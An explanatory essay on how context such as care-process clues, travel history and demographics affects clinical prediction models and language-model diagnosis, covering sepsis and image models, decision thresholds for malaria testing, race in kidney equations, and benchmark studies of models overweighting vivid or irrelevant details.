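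A deeper problem is that the definition of sepsis depended partly on what staff did. Wong and colleagues counted a patient as having sepsis only if an organ was failing and staff had both ordered a culture and given at least two doses of antibiotics. A patient whose sepsis nobody suspected therefore counted as not having it, and if the model had flagged that patient, the study would have recorded a false alarm. The model was also in use at these hospitals, so an alert could prompt the culture and antibiotics that made the patient count as a case. This probably did not happen often, since the share of patients with sepsis stayed close to its earlier level at all four systems.

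Testing habits also affected which patients the study could include. Epic advises hospitals to ignore scores from the first hour if the patient has no blood count yet. Wong and colleagues therefore left out patients who met the criteria in that hour without a blood count, which removed 30% of the sepsis cases in Michigan.

An antibiotic order on a list of sepsis factors is a care-process feature, because it reflects a doctor's decision to treat. A nurse or a second doctor might take the model's alert as independent confirmation that the patient has an infection, even though the score is partly based on the first doctor's opinion. If the first doctor was wrong, the alert would make the mistake harder to notice.

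### Clues in an image

These problems can also affect models trained on images, even though images show the body directly. Badgeley and colleagues reported in 2019 that a deep-learning model predicted hip fractures using confounding patient and healthcare variables. Lasko and colleagues cite this work as evidence that a model can pick up a site's habits from the pixels alone. They add that a powerful model can learn the clinical significance of an X-ray coming from a particular machine.

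Suppose a hospital uses a portable X-ray machine for patients who cannot stand, 30% of whom have a broken hip, and a fixed machine for everyone else, 3% of whom have one. A model that only recognised which machine took the image, a care-process feature, would rank most fracture patients above most others without detecting any fractures. A radiologist who saw a high score would assume that the model had found something in the bone, and might spend time looking for a crack or order another scan. The error is more dangerous for a patient with a fracture who can still walk, because they would go to the fixed machine and the model would give them a low score.

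Treatment also shows up in images. Doctors often drain the air around a collapsed lung through a chest tube, so a tube in the image is a good clue that a lung has collapsed. A model that relies on tubes will do well on old images, but the patients it finds are already being treated, and it may miss a newly collapsed lung that nobody has noticed.

*MedQA-MM* (Wang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) examines shortcuts in models that answer medical questions about images, using 7,706 multiple-choice questions from six sources, such as the image challenges that medical journals publish. A group of openly available models answered 62.6% correctly with the image, the question and the options. They answered 54.0% correctly without the image and 29.7% with only the options. In 306 questions, the wording gave a clue because the correct option was longer or more specific than the others. When the researchers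 evened out the options, accuracy fell by 6.6 percentage points.

These shortcuts come mostly from how people write exams. Wang and colleagues confirmed only nine questions in which a device or other trace of treatment revealed the answer, with another 48 borderline. The result is weak evidence about scanners and tubes in hospital images, but it shows that a model can score well on image questions without reading the image.

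In *Do Medical Vision Language Models Actually See?*, Zafar, Murali and colleagues (2026) replaced each image with a similar one that called for a different answer. Accuracy fell by at most 6.5 percentage points on medical questions, compared with 48 to 61 points on general ones. One model trained on medical images answered 58.8% of 400 medical questions correctly with the right image and 54.8% with no image.

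Zafar and colleagues then trained a model with an extra reward for changing its answer when the image changed. Accuracy rose from 56.5% in the original model to 63.3% in the new one. But when they scrambled the image, the new model kept its answer 70% of the time, more often than the original did. All the models were small by current standards, so the figures may not apply to the strongest systems.

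### Why shouldn't a model use the clues that doctors use?

Lasko and colleagues see no reason why a model should not use clinical context that it can infer from its inputs, though some researchers call these patterns shortcuts and treat them as a form of cheating. A radiologist also wants to know why a doctor ordered the film, who the doctor was, and what was happening to the patient at the time. A pathologist asks where in the body a sample came from and what led to the biopsy. Agniel and colleagues make a similar point about the 4 am blood test. The order reflects the doctor's experience, intuition and examination of the patient, which often appear nowhere else in the data.

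Information about how care is delivered can be useful when the only goal is prediction. *Identifying diseases in claims data using a machine learning approach* (2025) used bills from a large Swiss health insurer to predict which of 32 diseases hospital patients had. Spending on particular classes of drugs was often an important predictor, as was the type of service a doctor had provided. One purpose was to estimate how common diseases are. A diabetes drug is a good clue for that, even though it does not cause diabetes, as long as doctors keep prescribing it to the same kinds of patients. A hospital could also use night-time blood tests to forecast how many beds it will need.

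The clue becomes a problem when the person reading the prediction already knows it. Suppose the doctor at Hospital A examines the woman with the new knee, puts her chance of an embolism at 20%, and orders a D-dimer test for that reason. At this hospital, the order has a likelihood ratio of about 3.3, because 86% of patients with an embolism get the test and 26% of the others do. If the software uses the order and the doctor treats its warning as new evidence, the doctor will count the same suspicion twice, multiplying the odds by 3.3 and arriving at about 45%.

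The model also fails when doctors use its prediction to decide whether to order the test whose order it relies on as a clue. Suppose Hospital A uses the model to decide which patients need a D-dimer test. None of them has a test order yet, so they all look like the 700 patients whom doctors did not test, of whom 10 had an embolism. The model would give each of them a 1.4% risk, including the woman with the new knee, and a doctor who trusted that number might not order the test. In the old records, a missing order meant that a doctor had considered a clot and judged it unlikely, but now it means only that nobody has decided yet.

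Lasko and colleagues also warn of feedback loops. If a sepsis alert leads a nurse to order a lactate test, and the model counts the order as a sign of sepsis, the alert itself will raise the score. A radiologist who asks why a colleague ordered an X-ray can take the answer into account, and can notice if the hospital starts to X-ray everyone. Someone reading a single risk score can't tell how much of it came from the image and how much from the colleague's decision to order it.

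### When the model moves to another hospital

Researchers noticed early that such models perform poorly at sites other than the one where they were built. In 1961 Homer Warner built what Lasko and colleagues describe as the first probabilistic model of symptoms and disease, for heart defects present from birth, but it failed on patients from elsewhere. In 1966 Bruce and Yarnall found the same problem with data from three sites and attributed it to differences in conditional probabilities, such as how often patients with a given disease have a given symptom. By 1981 Tim de Dombal doubted that anyone could build a diagnostic program from one site's data that would work at others.

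Modern models have the same problem. CheXNet, a well-known model that detects pneumonia in chest X-rays, initially scored too high because its developers had put images of the same patients in both the training and test data. Even after they corrected this, it performed worse at other hospitals. Lasko and colleagues write that developers often add data from a second site and see the model's performance recover there, but then find that it does little better than chance at a third.

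Care habits are only one reason a model may fail at a new hospital. The model may have learned chance patterns in a small dataset, or the two hospitals may use different codes for the same blood test. The mix of patients may also differ, and a model can even look better at a new hospital where more patients are easy to classify. Lasko and colleagues know of no experiment that has measured how much each reason contributes, although they expect differences in how hospitals produce data to explain many failures.

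Lasko and colleagues propose splitting the model in two rather than removing every feature that depends on local habits. They think removing those features would discard too much, because nearly everything in a medical record depends on somebody's decision to measure it. A process model, trained separately at each site, would estimate the patient's true causes and effects from the local records. A disease model, shared by all sites, would make the prediction from those estimates. In the formula for P(Y | O, T), the disease model is the first factor and the process model is the second.

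Software that used eye scans to decide which patients needed a specialist made errors in 5.5% of cases on the type of scanner used in its training, but in 46% on another type. The software's first stage marked the layers of tissue in the scan, and its second looked for disease in those layers. Its developers retrained only the first stage for the new scanner, and the error rate on that scanner fell to 3%.

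The method succeeded because the developers knew which layers to look for and could label them by eye, which nobody can do for the true state of a patient with possible sepsis. Lasko and colleagues point to statistical methods meant to infer such hidden states from records, but in 2024 they knew of no complete version of their proposal.

Hospitals can also retrain the whole model on their own patients, which is simpler and often works well. The second version of Epic's sepsis model is retrained this way, but the score needed to catch 60% of cases still ranged from 14 in Michigan to 37 at Emory. If Michigan had used Emory's cut-off, it would have missed more than 40% of its cases. Retraining also fits the model more closely to local habits, so a hospital that changes when it orders lactate tests may have to retrain it again.

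## When should context change a ranking?

The doctor calculates that the woman with the new knee has a little under a 15% chance of a pulmonary embolism. She probably has something else, and a list sorted by probability might well begin with a chest infection. The doctor will still look for a clot first, because a missed clot can kill her and the first test needs only a blood sample. A list of "top diagnoses" can therefore rank illnesses by how probable they are or by how much it matters to act on them.

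Context changes the first ranking whenever it changes a probability enough to alter the order, but it should change what a doctor does only when it moves a probability past the point where acting becomes worthwhile.

### The decision threshold

Pauker and Kassirer worked out where that point lies in *The threshold approach to clinical decision making* (1980). Let p be the probability that a patient has a disease, B the benefit of treating someone who has it, and H the harm of treating someone who doesn't. Treatment does more good than harm on average if

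```
p × B > (1 − p) × H,   which rearranges to   p > H / (H + B)
```

If the benefit of treatment is nine times the harm, a doctor should treat a disease whenever its probability is above 10%, even if another explanation is more probable.

The same rule can be used to decide when to test. Suppose a man has a fever after a trip to Nigeria, where malaria is common. A malaria test would do him 1 unit of harm, counting the needle, the expense and the wait, and missing malaria would do him 100. The test therefore harms him by 1 if he doesn't have malaria and has a net benefit of 99 if he does. It is worth doing if his chance of having malaria is above 1/(1 + 99), or 1%.

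The table adds three other illnesses, also with invented figures. Each test costs 1 unit and finds every case, so the average gain from testing is the probability of the illness times the harm of missing it, minus 1.

| Possible illness | Probability | Harm if missed | Test if probability exceeds | Average gain from testing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary viral infection | 70% | 1 | 100% | −0.3 |
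| Pneumonia | 10% | 20 | 5% | 1.0 |
| Malaria | 5% | 100 | 1% | 4.0 |
| Typhoid fever | 3% | 50 | 2% | 0.5 |

Malaria is third by probability and first by gain from testing. A viral infection is by far the most probable illness, but a test for it isn't worth doing. If the man had gone to Norway instead, malaria would drop to the bottom of both rankings. The trip matters to the doctor whether it led to the illness, as it would have if he has malaria, or is only context, as it would be if he caught flu after his return.

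Tests can be wrong, so Pauker and Kassirer described two thresholds for the probability of disease. Below the lower one, a doctor should neither test nor treat, and above the upper one, a doctor should treat without testing. Suppose the malaria test misses 1% of cases and wrongly flags 1% of people without malaria, and unnecessary treatment does 5 units of harm. The lower threshold is about 1.1% and the upper one about 66%.

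### Who sets the weights?

To do the calculation, someone has to decide how bad each mistake is, and people disagree. In *Piloting a new method to estimate action thresholds in medicine*, Jacobs, Keter and colleagues (2023) asked groups of postgraduate students, most of them doctors, to list the harms of acting wrongly and of failing to act. Each student then divided 100 points among the harms. The share of points given to the harms of acting wrongly is the threshold, which equals H/(H + B).

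Two groups considered when to switch a patient with HIV to second-line drugs in a poor country in the early 2000s. One group's threshold was 24%, while the other's was 46% at first and 42% when the students repeated the exercise. The thresholds also depended on the method. For treating drug-resistant tuberculosis, the students' points gave thresholds of 50% or more, but their decisions about individual cases implied about 36%. Software that ranks illnesses by urgency has weights like these built in, and a hospital that chose different weights would get a different order.

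Djulbegovic, Hozo and colleagues (2018), in *The threshold model revisited*, write that doctors have made little use of the threshold model, because its answers often look implausibly far from what doctors do. They suggest that one reason is double counting. The original formula assumes that the probability of the disease is separate from the harm it does, but sometimes the disease is the very event that treatment is meant to prevent. If the woman with the new knee does have a clot, her doctor will have to decide after several months whether she should stay on anti-clotting drugs to prevent another. Djulbegovic and colleagues would then compare her risk of a second clot with a different threshold:

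```
threshold = harm of treatment / share of events that treatment prevents
```

If the drugs caused serious bleeding in 2% of patients and prevented 80% of second clots, she should continue if her risk of another clot was above 2.5%. If she thought a serious bleed was twice as bad as a clot, the threshold would double to 5%. Two patients with the same risk could then reasonably make different choices.

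### How likely is malaria after a trip to Nigeria?

Official guidance supports the low threshold for malaria. *Post-Travel Evaluation of the Ill Traveler* (Huits, Hamer and Libman, 2026), a chapter of the US government's travel-medicine handbook, tells clinicians to rule out malaria in everyone who develops a fever after visiting an area where it is endemic. It calls for results within a few hours, and repeat tests over the next day or two if nothing else explains the fever.

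The assumption that a viral illness is far more likely is less certain. Huits and colleagues call malaria the most common cause of fever without an obvious source after travel to sub-Saharan Africa. Van Dessel, Vanbrabant and colleagues write in their 2026 review for emergency doctors, *Fever in the Returning Traveler*, that most fevers after travel come from common infections unrelated to the trip, such as influenza and COVID-19. Both statements can be true because the first covers only one region and excludes fevers with an obvious source.

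The answer also depends on the clinic. In records from an international network of specialist travel clinics, malaria accounted for 69% of feverish illness in travellers returning from Western Africa, which includes Nigeria (Mendelson, Han and colleagues, 2014, *Regional Variation in Travel-related Illness acquired in Africa, March 1997–May 2011*). That figure is probably too high for an ordinary hospital, because specialist clinics see patients whom other doctors already suspect of having a tropical disease.

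*Imported diseases in travellers presenting to the emergency department* (Desmet, Henckaerts and colleagues, 2023) covers a general emergency department in Leuven, Belgium. Of 173 patients who had returned from sub-Saharan Africa and had a malaria test, 38 (22%) had malaria. It was the most common specific diagnosis, but most patients had something else. *A review of Imported Fever presentations* (O'Regan, Patchett and colleagues, 2026), an Irish hospital audit, also found that 22% of imported fevers were malaria, and that 45% had viral causes. In a general hospital, a viral illness may therefore be about twice as likely as malaria after such a trip. The 5% in the invented example is too low, but any of the real figures would justify a test.

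At 69%, the man would be just above the upper threshold, so according to the calculation the doctor should treat him without a test. Huits and colleagues advise against that except in rare circumstances. A test can also identify the species of malaria parasite, which affects the choice of drugs, but the calculation doesn't include that benefit.

### Details that move a probability past the threshold

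Some context greatly changes the probability of malaria without changing what to do. None of the 40 patients with malaria in Leuven had taken a full course of preventive tablets. If a full course prevented nine cases in ten, taking it would lower a feverish traveller's chance of malaria from 22% to about 3%. That is still above 1%, and Huits and colleagues recommend testing patients for malaria whether or not they have taken preventive tablets.

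Other details do justify leaving out the test. Van Dessel and colleagues give the example of a traveller who develops a fever the day after spending one night in a malarial area. Malaria is biologically implausible in this case because its most dangerous form usually takes more than a week to cause symptoms. Risk also varies within a country. Malaria occurs in parts of north-eastern South Africa but not in Cape Town, and in the specialist clinics' records only 2% of feverish travellers from Southern Africa had it. A model given only "Africa" as the travel history would treat very different risks as the same.

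A base rate also has to come from people like the patient. *Arthropod-borne diseases among travellers arriving in Europe from Africa, 2015 to 2019* reports 20,657 malaria cases among 15.4 million travellers from Western Africa, or about 1 in 750. That is below the 1% threshold, so testing every healthy passenger would make little sense. But a fever raises the probability enough to make the test worthwhile.

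Outbreaks can change the ranking within weeks. Contagion, a news site on infectious diseases, has reported that an Ebola outbreak in the Democratic Republic of the Congo passed 10,000 cases and that US health officials cited its spread to Kenya and Nigeria. A doctor would then have to consider Ebola in the man with the fever, even if it was very unlikely, because a missed case could infect staff and other patients. If his fever began more than 21 days after he left Nigeria, the risk would be negligible, based on the incubation periods that Huits and colleagues give. A model trained before the outbreak could not take it into account unless someone supplied the news.

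Past deaths are a poor guide to how urgent an illness is. Only about 0.3% of people diagnosed with malaria in the United States die, according to Huits and colleagues. A model that ranked illnesses by deaths in hospital records could put malaria near the bottom because the records describe patients who received treatment. The pneumonia models put asthma near the bottom for the same reason.

### What happens when context is added or removed?

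Asiedu, Tomasev and colleagues (2024), in *Contextual Evaluation of Large Language Models for Classifying Tropical and Infectious Diseases*, measured how much different kinds of context help a language model name a disease. They used 52 short invented cases from the TRINDs (tropical and infectious diseases) collection. Each case gave general symptoms, more specific symptoms, age and gender, a place where the disease occurs, and a habit or other risk factor. For example, the case for sleeping sickness describes a 28-year-old man who lives in Uige province, owns domestic animals, and has a fever, headaches, a rash, confusion and unusual daytime sleepiness.

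The researchers removed parts of the cases in different combinations and asked Gemini Ultra, a Google model, for the single most likely diagnosis. They ran each version five times.

| What the model received | Correct diagnoses |
|---|---|
| Everything | 61.5% |
| All symptoms only | 46.8% |
| All symptoms, age and gender | 44.9% |
| Everything except the specific symptoms | 44.5% |

The best combination was symptoms, location and risk factors, without age and gender. Context therefore helped, but it could not make up for missing findings. When seven human experts rated what had helped them with the same cases, most similarly put symptoms first, followed by risk factors, location, and then age and gender.

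Asiedu and colleagues also replaced each location with San Francisco, where the diseases are less likely to occur. Accuracy fell in every combination that included a location, but it fell least when the model also had all the symptoms and the risk factors. The drop may be reasonable, because a person with those symptoms who lives in San Francisco and hasn't travelled is less likely to have sleeping sickness, and a good doctor might also change the answer. The researchers warn of a more practical danger from software that detects where patients are now without asking where they have been. A phone, for example, would place the man with the fever in his home town rather than in Nigeria.

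*Benchmarking LLMs for global health* (Asiedu, 2025) reports the same pattern with a later model, Gemini 1.5. Both models are now old, so current ones may well score higher.

The test has two other limits. Every case described a tropical or infectious disease, and the instructions told the model that it was an expert in them, so the test could not show whether the model would wrongly diagnose malaria in a traveller with an ordinary chest infection. The test also scored only the most likely diagnosis, so it measured ranking by probability, not by need for action. A model could correctly tell the man with the fever that he probably has a virus but fail to recommend a malaria test.

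### Will the model ask?

The TRINDs tests gave the model the context from the start. In practice, a patient may not mention a trip and a doctor may not think of malaria. In Leuven, five of the 40 patients with malaria had seen a clinician before anyone considered malaria. One had gone to a family doctor after five days of shivering and weakness and left with paracetamol. Four days later he arrived at the emergency department with severe malaria and a change in consciousness, and he needed intensive care.

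In *Information-seeking failures of large language models in agentic clinical reasoning*, Braitsch, Schmalbrock and colleagues (2026) tested whether language models request the information they need. They gave 32 models 20 difficult cases of blood cancer. Each case had three rounds: the first appointment, the first week in hospital, and the choice of long-term treatment. The model received a short description and could request further information, one item at a time, before it gave a diagnosis and a treatment plan. A language model scored the answers, and the researchers checked its scoring against an experienced specialist's.

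| Round | Average requests | Share of available information obtained | Average score |
|---|---|---|---|
| First appointment | 7.5 | 56.8% | 58.0% |
| First week in hospital | 4.2 | 56.7% | 55.1% |
| Long-term treatment | 1.8 | 25.7% | 51.2% |

The best model, Claude Opus 4.6, scored 68.1% overall. In the last round, several models requested only one or two items and never received the genetic results that doctors use to choose a treatment. Scores also fell because the last round required a more exact diagnosis. A model that correctly named the type of leukaemia could lose marks for leaving out its genetic subtype.

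Models that obtained more of the available information tended to score higher (correlation 0.69). This does not prove that asking more questions would improve a given model, because better models may ask more questions. Of 323 first-round diagnoses that were wrong or only partly right, 66% were still not fully right in the last round.

These problems were hard to detect from the models' written reasoning. Braitsch and colleagues scored the reasoning of 17 models on a scale designed for doctors, and 91% of the samples passed the threshold for high quality. Models with better reasoning scores tended to be more accurate, but one that scored 8.9 out of 10 for reasoning was only 56% accurate. A clinician cannot tell from a well-argued ranking alone that the model failed to ask an important question.

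The cases involved cancer specialists' decisions, so they don't show how often a model would fail to ask about travel. The threshold rule suggests that a model should nearly always ask patients with a fever whether they have travelled, because the question takes almost no time and the answer can move malaria from the bottom of the list to the top.

### Age, sex, race and income

Demographic facts are the hardest kind of context to use, because they can stand for a cause, a difference in prevalence or a stereotype. These can get mixed up, as with malaria. People who travel to visit friends and relatives have a higher risk than other travellers, and made up 47% of the malaria cases in the specialist clinics' records. Huits and colleagues explain that these travellers often stay longer and go to more remote places, and may get no medical advice before they leave.

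A model that is given a patient's ethnicity but not the purpose of the trip may use ethnicity as a rough substitute. It would then overestimate the risk for a British businessman of Nigerian descent who spent two nights in a hotel in Lagos, and underestimate it for a white aid worker who spent three months in a village. If the model were given where each of them stayed, for how long and with what precautions, ethnicity would add little.

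A model can do harm by exaggerating a real difference in prevalence between groups. In 2024 Zack and colleagues asked GPT-4 to invent typical patients with various diseases, and found that it overstated how much prevalence differed between demographic groups. Sarcoidosis, an inflammatory disease, is more common in Black Americans, but nearly all the sarcoidosis patients GPT-4 invented were Black.

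In an invented example, 5% of patients with certain symptoms have a disease, and the disease is three times as common in a group that makes up 10% of those patients. The risk is then 12.5% inside the group and 4.2% outside it, and a quarter of the people with the disease belong to the group. If a model behaves as if 90% of the people with the disease belong to the group, it will estimate a risk of 45% inside the group and 0.6% outside it. If the threshold for testing is a 1% risk, the model would advise against testing anyone outside the group, although they include three-quarters of the people with the disease.

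Bhansali, Westover and Goldenholz (2025), in *Is it possible to vaccinate AI against bias?*, tested whether social details change a model's answers. They wrote two epilepsy cases, one about diagnosis and one about treatment, and made two versions of each with the same medical facts. In the diagnosis case, the patient was either a male banker from Texas or an undocumented woman from Mexico who smelled bad and wore dirty clothes. Both patients had collapsed and shaken three times, and had normal brain scans and recordings. They gave each version to six models ten times, then repeated the test with an instruction to disregard irrelevant facts.

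| Case | Instruction added? | Correct for the affluent man | Correct for the poor woman |
|---|---|---|---|
| Diagnosis | No | 58% | 13% |
| Diagnosis | Yes | 68% | 42% |
| Treatment | No | 63% | 38% |
| Treatment | Yes | 67% | 58% |

The instruction narrowed both gaps on average, but its effect varied by model. Gemini 3 Pro went from no correct diagnoses for the woman to ten out of ten, while Claude Sonnet 4.5 went from three to none. A small gap can also be misleading. Without the instruction, Claude Opus 4.5 had no gap in the diagnosis case because it got every answer wrong for both patients.

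With only two cases, the study can't show how common the problem is. It also changed sex, origin, occupation and appearance together, so it can't show which of them affected the answers. Sex and origin could be medically relevant, because seizure-like attacks with a psychological cause are more common in women, and a tapeworm infection that causes epilepsy is more common in Mexico than in Texas. The smell and the dirty clothes are much harder to defend as evidence against epilepsy. An instruction to ignore "irrelevant" facts leaves that classification to the model.

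Asiedu and colleagues, by contrast, found no significant difference in accuracy when they changed only the race or gender in the TRINDs cases. Those cases usually had more specific clues to the disease, and the changes were smaller. An average can also hide changes in individual answers if some improve while others get worse.

Doctors have already had to decide how to handle race in a formula for kidney function. Laboratories use creatinine levels to estimate how well the kidneys filter blood. An equation published in 2009 and widely used in the United States multiplied the estimate by 1.159 if the patient was Black, because Black participants in the underlying studies had, on average, higher creatinine at the same measured kidney function. The equation used race as a proxy for the unknown cause of that difference.

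The race multiplier could move a patient across a threshold. In the United States, adults can start building up waiting time for a kidney transplant when their estimated filtration rate falls to 20. A patient whose estimate was 18 without the multiplier had an estimate of about 21 with it, from the same blood result, and could not start until the disease got worse. In 2021 a task force of two American kidney organisations recommended a new equation that leaves race out.

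The new creatinine equation tends to underestimate kidney function slightly in Black patients and overestimate it in others. An estimate that is too low can lead a doctor to withhold a drug or reduce its dose. The task force therefore also called for wider use of a blood test for cystatin C, which depends less on muscle mass than creatinine does. Equations that combine the two tests are more accurate than the new creatinine equation, and they do not use the patient's race.

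## Do language models give striking details too much weight?

When a man has a fever after a trip to Nigeria, his doctor should order a malaria test, even though a viral infection is probably the better explanation. A language model advising the doctor must raise its estimate of the probability of malaria enormously because of the trip, but still rank a viral infection as more likely. In *Contextual Cue Susceptibility in Clinical AI*, Nadkarni and Omar test whether models can do this, and they include a case very similar to this man's.

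### Adding one detail to a case

The research team at the Icahn School of Medicine at Mount Sinai in New York wrote 100 short cases about complaints that family doctors and urgent-care clinics see, such as coughs, headaches, chest pain and rashes. Each case had two versions that differed by one piece of context, such as a trip, an exposure, a job or a relative's illness. In one case, a 22-year-old man has had a fever, a cough and aching muscles for five days. The second version adds that he returned from Nigeria about a week ago.

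Both versions offered the same four diagnoses. For the young man, the team counted an upper respiratory infection as correct. Malaria was the "lure", a plausible but less probable diagnosis that the added detail brings to mind.

In June 2026 the researchers gave both versions to 22 models, with the options in four different orders, and asked for the single most probable diagnosis. They also recruited 47 clinicians: 20 senior doctors, 17 doctors in specialist training, 8 medical students and 2 people in other clinical roles. Each clinician answered 24 questions drawn from 21 of the 100 cases, and half of the questions included the added detail. The table compares answers to those 21 cases. The three strongest models were Claude Opus 4.8, GPT-5.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro.

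| Who answered | Chose the lure without the detail | Chose the lure with it | Correct without the detail | Correct with it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clinicians | 2.0% | 27.8% | 86.3% | 54.6% |
| All models | 1.4% | 84.9% | 90.9% | 12.4% |
| Three strongest models | 0.1% | 59.4% | 99.1% | 39.0% |

The models did better than the clinicians when the detail was left out, but when it was included, all 22 chose the lure more often than the clinicians did. The models' rates ranged from 54% for GPT-5.5 to 100% for Gemma 4 26B, a smaller Google model. Excluding the medical students lowers the clinicians' rate only to 25%.

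The figures for individual models can vary widely between runs. Gemini 3.1 Pro was tested twice with the same settings, and the published averages imply that it chose the lure in about 85% of answers in one run and 67% in the other. Both figures are still far above the clinicians' 28%.

### How far should the trip move the answer?

Nadkarni and Omar describe malaria as "far less probable" than a common viral illness for the young man, which is probably too strong. At a general hospital, a virus is perhaps only twice as likely as malaria after such a trip. His cough makes a respiratory infection more likely still, so the team's answer is reasonable in that setting. At a specialist travel clinic, where malaria causes most fevers after travel to Western Africa, "malaria" might well be the right answer.

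The researchers argue that prevalence doesn't affect their comparison, because the two versions of a case differ only in the detail. They are right about how much the detail changes the answers, but whether the new answer is a mistake still depends on prevalence.

The correct change in the odds is also very large. Suppose the odds of malaria against a virus are 1 to 10,000 for a feverish man who has not left New York, and 1 to 2 for one who has been to Nigeria. The trip should then multiply the odds by 5,000. A model that multiplied them by 11,000 would put malaria just ahead and choose it. It would have exaggerated the evidence by a factor of 2.2, a small error for a model that was given no numbers.

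A forced choice doesn't show how large such an error is. The researchers set the models to give their top answer with as little random variation as possible, so a model that slightly favours malaria will choose it nearly every time. The 59% is the share of answers in which the models chose the lure, and the errors in probability behind those answers could be large or small.

Choosing the lure might also do little harm in this case. A good doctor would order a malaria test whichever diagnosis came first, so a model that answered "malaria" would not change the next step. That answer would do harm if the doctor treated the man for malaria without a test, or stopped looking for pneumonia.

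Caution doesn't seem to explain the clinicians' choices, however. The form recorded a reason each time a clinician picked the lure, which happened 157 times in cases with the detail. The recorded reason was fixing on a detail of the case for 96 of these choices, believing the lure was the most probable diagnosis for 52, and trying to rule out something serious for only two.

The researchers had no such record for the models, so they searched samples of 500 explanations for set phrases. When the detail was present, 59% of explanations mentioned it and 40% used it to justify the lure. The share with phrases about how common a disease is fell from 40% to 29%. The search was crude, since it also found "mentions" of the detail in 6% of explanations for cases that did not contain it. A model's stated reasons may also differ from what affected its answer. But a doctor would read those reasons, and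 many of the explanations used the trip to support the wrong diagnosis.

### The other 79 cases

The clinicians saw only 21 of the 100 cases, and those 21 were unusually clear. Without any added detail, the three strongest models matched the team's answer 99% of the time on the 21 cases but only 65% of the time on all 100. Subtracting the results for the 21 cases from the results for all 100 gives the results for the other 79.

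| Cases, three strongest models | Correct without the detail | Correct with it | Chose the lure without the detail | Chose the lure with it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The 21 that clinicians also answered | 99% | 39% | 0% | 59% |
| The other 79 | 56% | 46% | 29% | 48% |

The detail lowered accuracy by 60 percentage points in the first group and by 10 in the second. In the second group, the share of answers that chose the lure rose by about 20 points, but half of that increase replaced other wrong answers.

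Either the models are poor at the other 79 cases or the team's answers to them are debatable. Doctors on the team checked every case against prevalence data and clinical guidelines. Clinicians from outside the team answered only the 21 cases, and agreed with the intended diagnosis 86% of the time without the added detail. A "wrong" answer on the other 79 is weaker evidence of a mistake because they had no such outside check.

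The researchers fixed the clinicians' questions before collecting any data, so they did not pick the 21 cases for their dramatic results. Still, the 59% figure applies to cases with a clear answer and one tempting alternative, and it does not estimate how often these models would make mistakes in a clinic. The clear cases are also the most worrying, because the models almost always answered them correctly without the striking detail.

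### Changing the instructions

The researchers also repeated the test on all 100 cases with two other instructions. One told the models to prioritize base rates and the whole presentation, and to treat vivid details as decisive only if they materially changed the probability. The other told them to avoid missing rare or serious diseases and to give substantial weight to unusual exposures, travel and family history. The table shows the results for the three strongest models.

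| Instruction | Chose the lure without the detail | Chose the lure with it | Added by the detail |
|---|---|---|---|
| Choose the most probable diagnosis | 22.6% | 50.7% | 28 points |
| Favour base rates | 15.9% | 25.6% | 10 points |
| Avoid missing serious disease | 42.2% | 73.5% | 31 points |

The last column matters most. The instruction to avoid missing serious disease raised the lure's share from 51% to 74%, but most of that rise also occurred in the cases without the detail. The models became more likely to name a serious disease in general, but hardly more sensitive to the trip. The 74% is also not a failure rate, because the models were told to attend to serious diseases and could give only one answer, which the researchers still scored by whether it was the most probable.

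The base-rate instruction reduced the effect of the detail by about two-thirds. With it, Claude Opus 4.8 was right in 75% of cases whether or not they included the detail. The instruction helped less in the main group of 20 models, where the detail still added 18 points. It also raised the strongest models' accuracy in cases without the detail from 65% to 73%. Some of these models' disagreement with the team was therefore about how to weigh common diseases against serious ones, and an instruction could change it.

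The test favoured this seemingly easy remedy. The instruction named travel, animal exposure, family history and occupation, the kinds of detail the researchers had planted. They had also revised or removed any case in which the detail made the lure the most probable diagnosis. A model that ignored all travel history would have done very well on this test, but it would be dangerous in a hospital that sees travellers with malaria.

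### Without a list of options

Seeing a list of possible answers can make a model more accurate. In a pilot test reported in *Green Shielding* (Li, Sanchez and colleagues, 2026), hiding the options lowered GPT-4.1-mini's accuracy on diagnostic exam questions by 22 percentage points. Models also tend to choose an option even when none is right. In *Quantifying and Mitigating Premature Closure in Frontier LLMs*, Handler, Bedi and Shah (2026) removed the correct option from 500 exam questions, and five leading models picked one of the remaining options 55% to 81% of the time.

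The list can't explain the whole contextual-cue result, because malaria was on it in both versions. An older experiment found a similar effect without a list. In *Bias Sensitivity in Diagnostic Decision-Making*, Schmidt, Rotgans and Mamede (2024) gave ChatGPT cases that Dutch trainee doctors had already diagnosed in their own words. One case described a patient with stomach cancer. The altered version added that the patient smoked, had long taken anti-inflammatory painkillers, and had a father with a stomach ulcer, all of which suggest an ulcer.

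| Position of the misleading details | Trainee doctors correct | GPT-4 correct |
|---|---|---|
| None added | 54% | 58% |
| At the end of the case | 44% | 34% |
| At the start of the case | 39% | 25% |

Misleading details in the case lowered GPT-4's accuracy more than the trainees', although the difference was not statistically significant. The trainees' accuracy also fell by about 15 points if they had recently seen a similar-looking patient with another disease. GPT-4's accuracy did not change when the researchers showed it the same earlier material.

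### Details that should count for nothing

A trip to Nigeria is real evidence for malaria, so it is hard to say exactly how much weight is too much. Vishwanath, Alyakin and colleagues (2025), in *Medical large language models are easily distracted*, avoided this difficulty by adding one irrelevant sentence to each question in MedQA, a set of medical licensing questions. Some sentences used a medical word in a non-medical sense, and others gave a medical fact about somebody else. One question described a drowsy man who smelled of alcohol. The added sentence said that his aunt's friend carried sweets because she got low blood sugar. GPT-4o wrongly chose low blood sugar as the cause of the man's symptoms and cited the sweets as support.

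Accuracy fell by 1 to 18 percentage points, depending on the model. Commercial models lost just under 4 points on average, while general-purpose open models lost about 11. Telling the models to ignore irrelevant information made no significant difference. Giving them passages from a medical textbook often lowered accuracy further, with effects ranging from a loss of 10 points to a gain of 2.

To make the distractions stronger, Hong, Son and colleagues (2026), in *EXCISE*, had a language model write eight sentences for each wrong option, then kept the one that most strongly drew the same model towards a wrong answer. Nine open models scored 19 to 32 points lower on the resulting questions. Because the researchers selected the most misleading sentences, these figures don't measure how often a patient's stray remark would mislead a model.

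Hong and colleagues also show why a test needs details that point to the right answer as well as details that mislead. Earlier research had linked certain internal components of language models to distraction. When Hong and colleagues switched off such components in four models, accuracy on the misleading questions rose from 41% to 59%. But when the added sentence pointed to the correct option, accuracy fell from 79% to 33%, because the models had begun to avoid whatever the sentence suggested. Blocking the models' access to the sentence worked better, and accuracy was about 65% in both situations.

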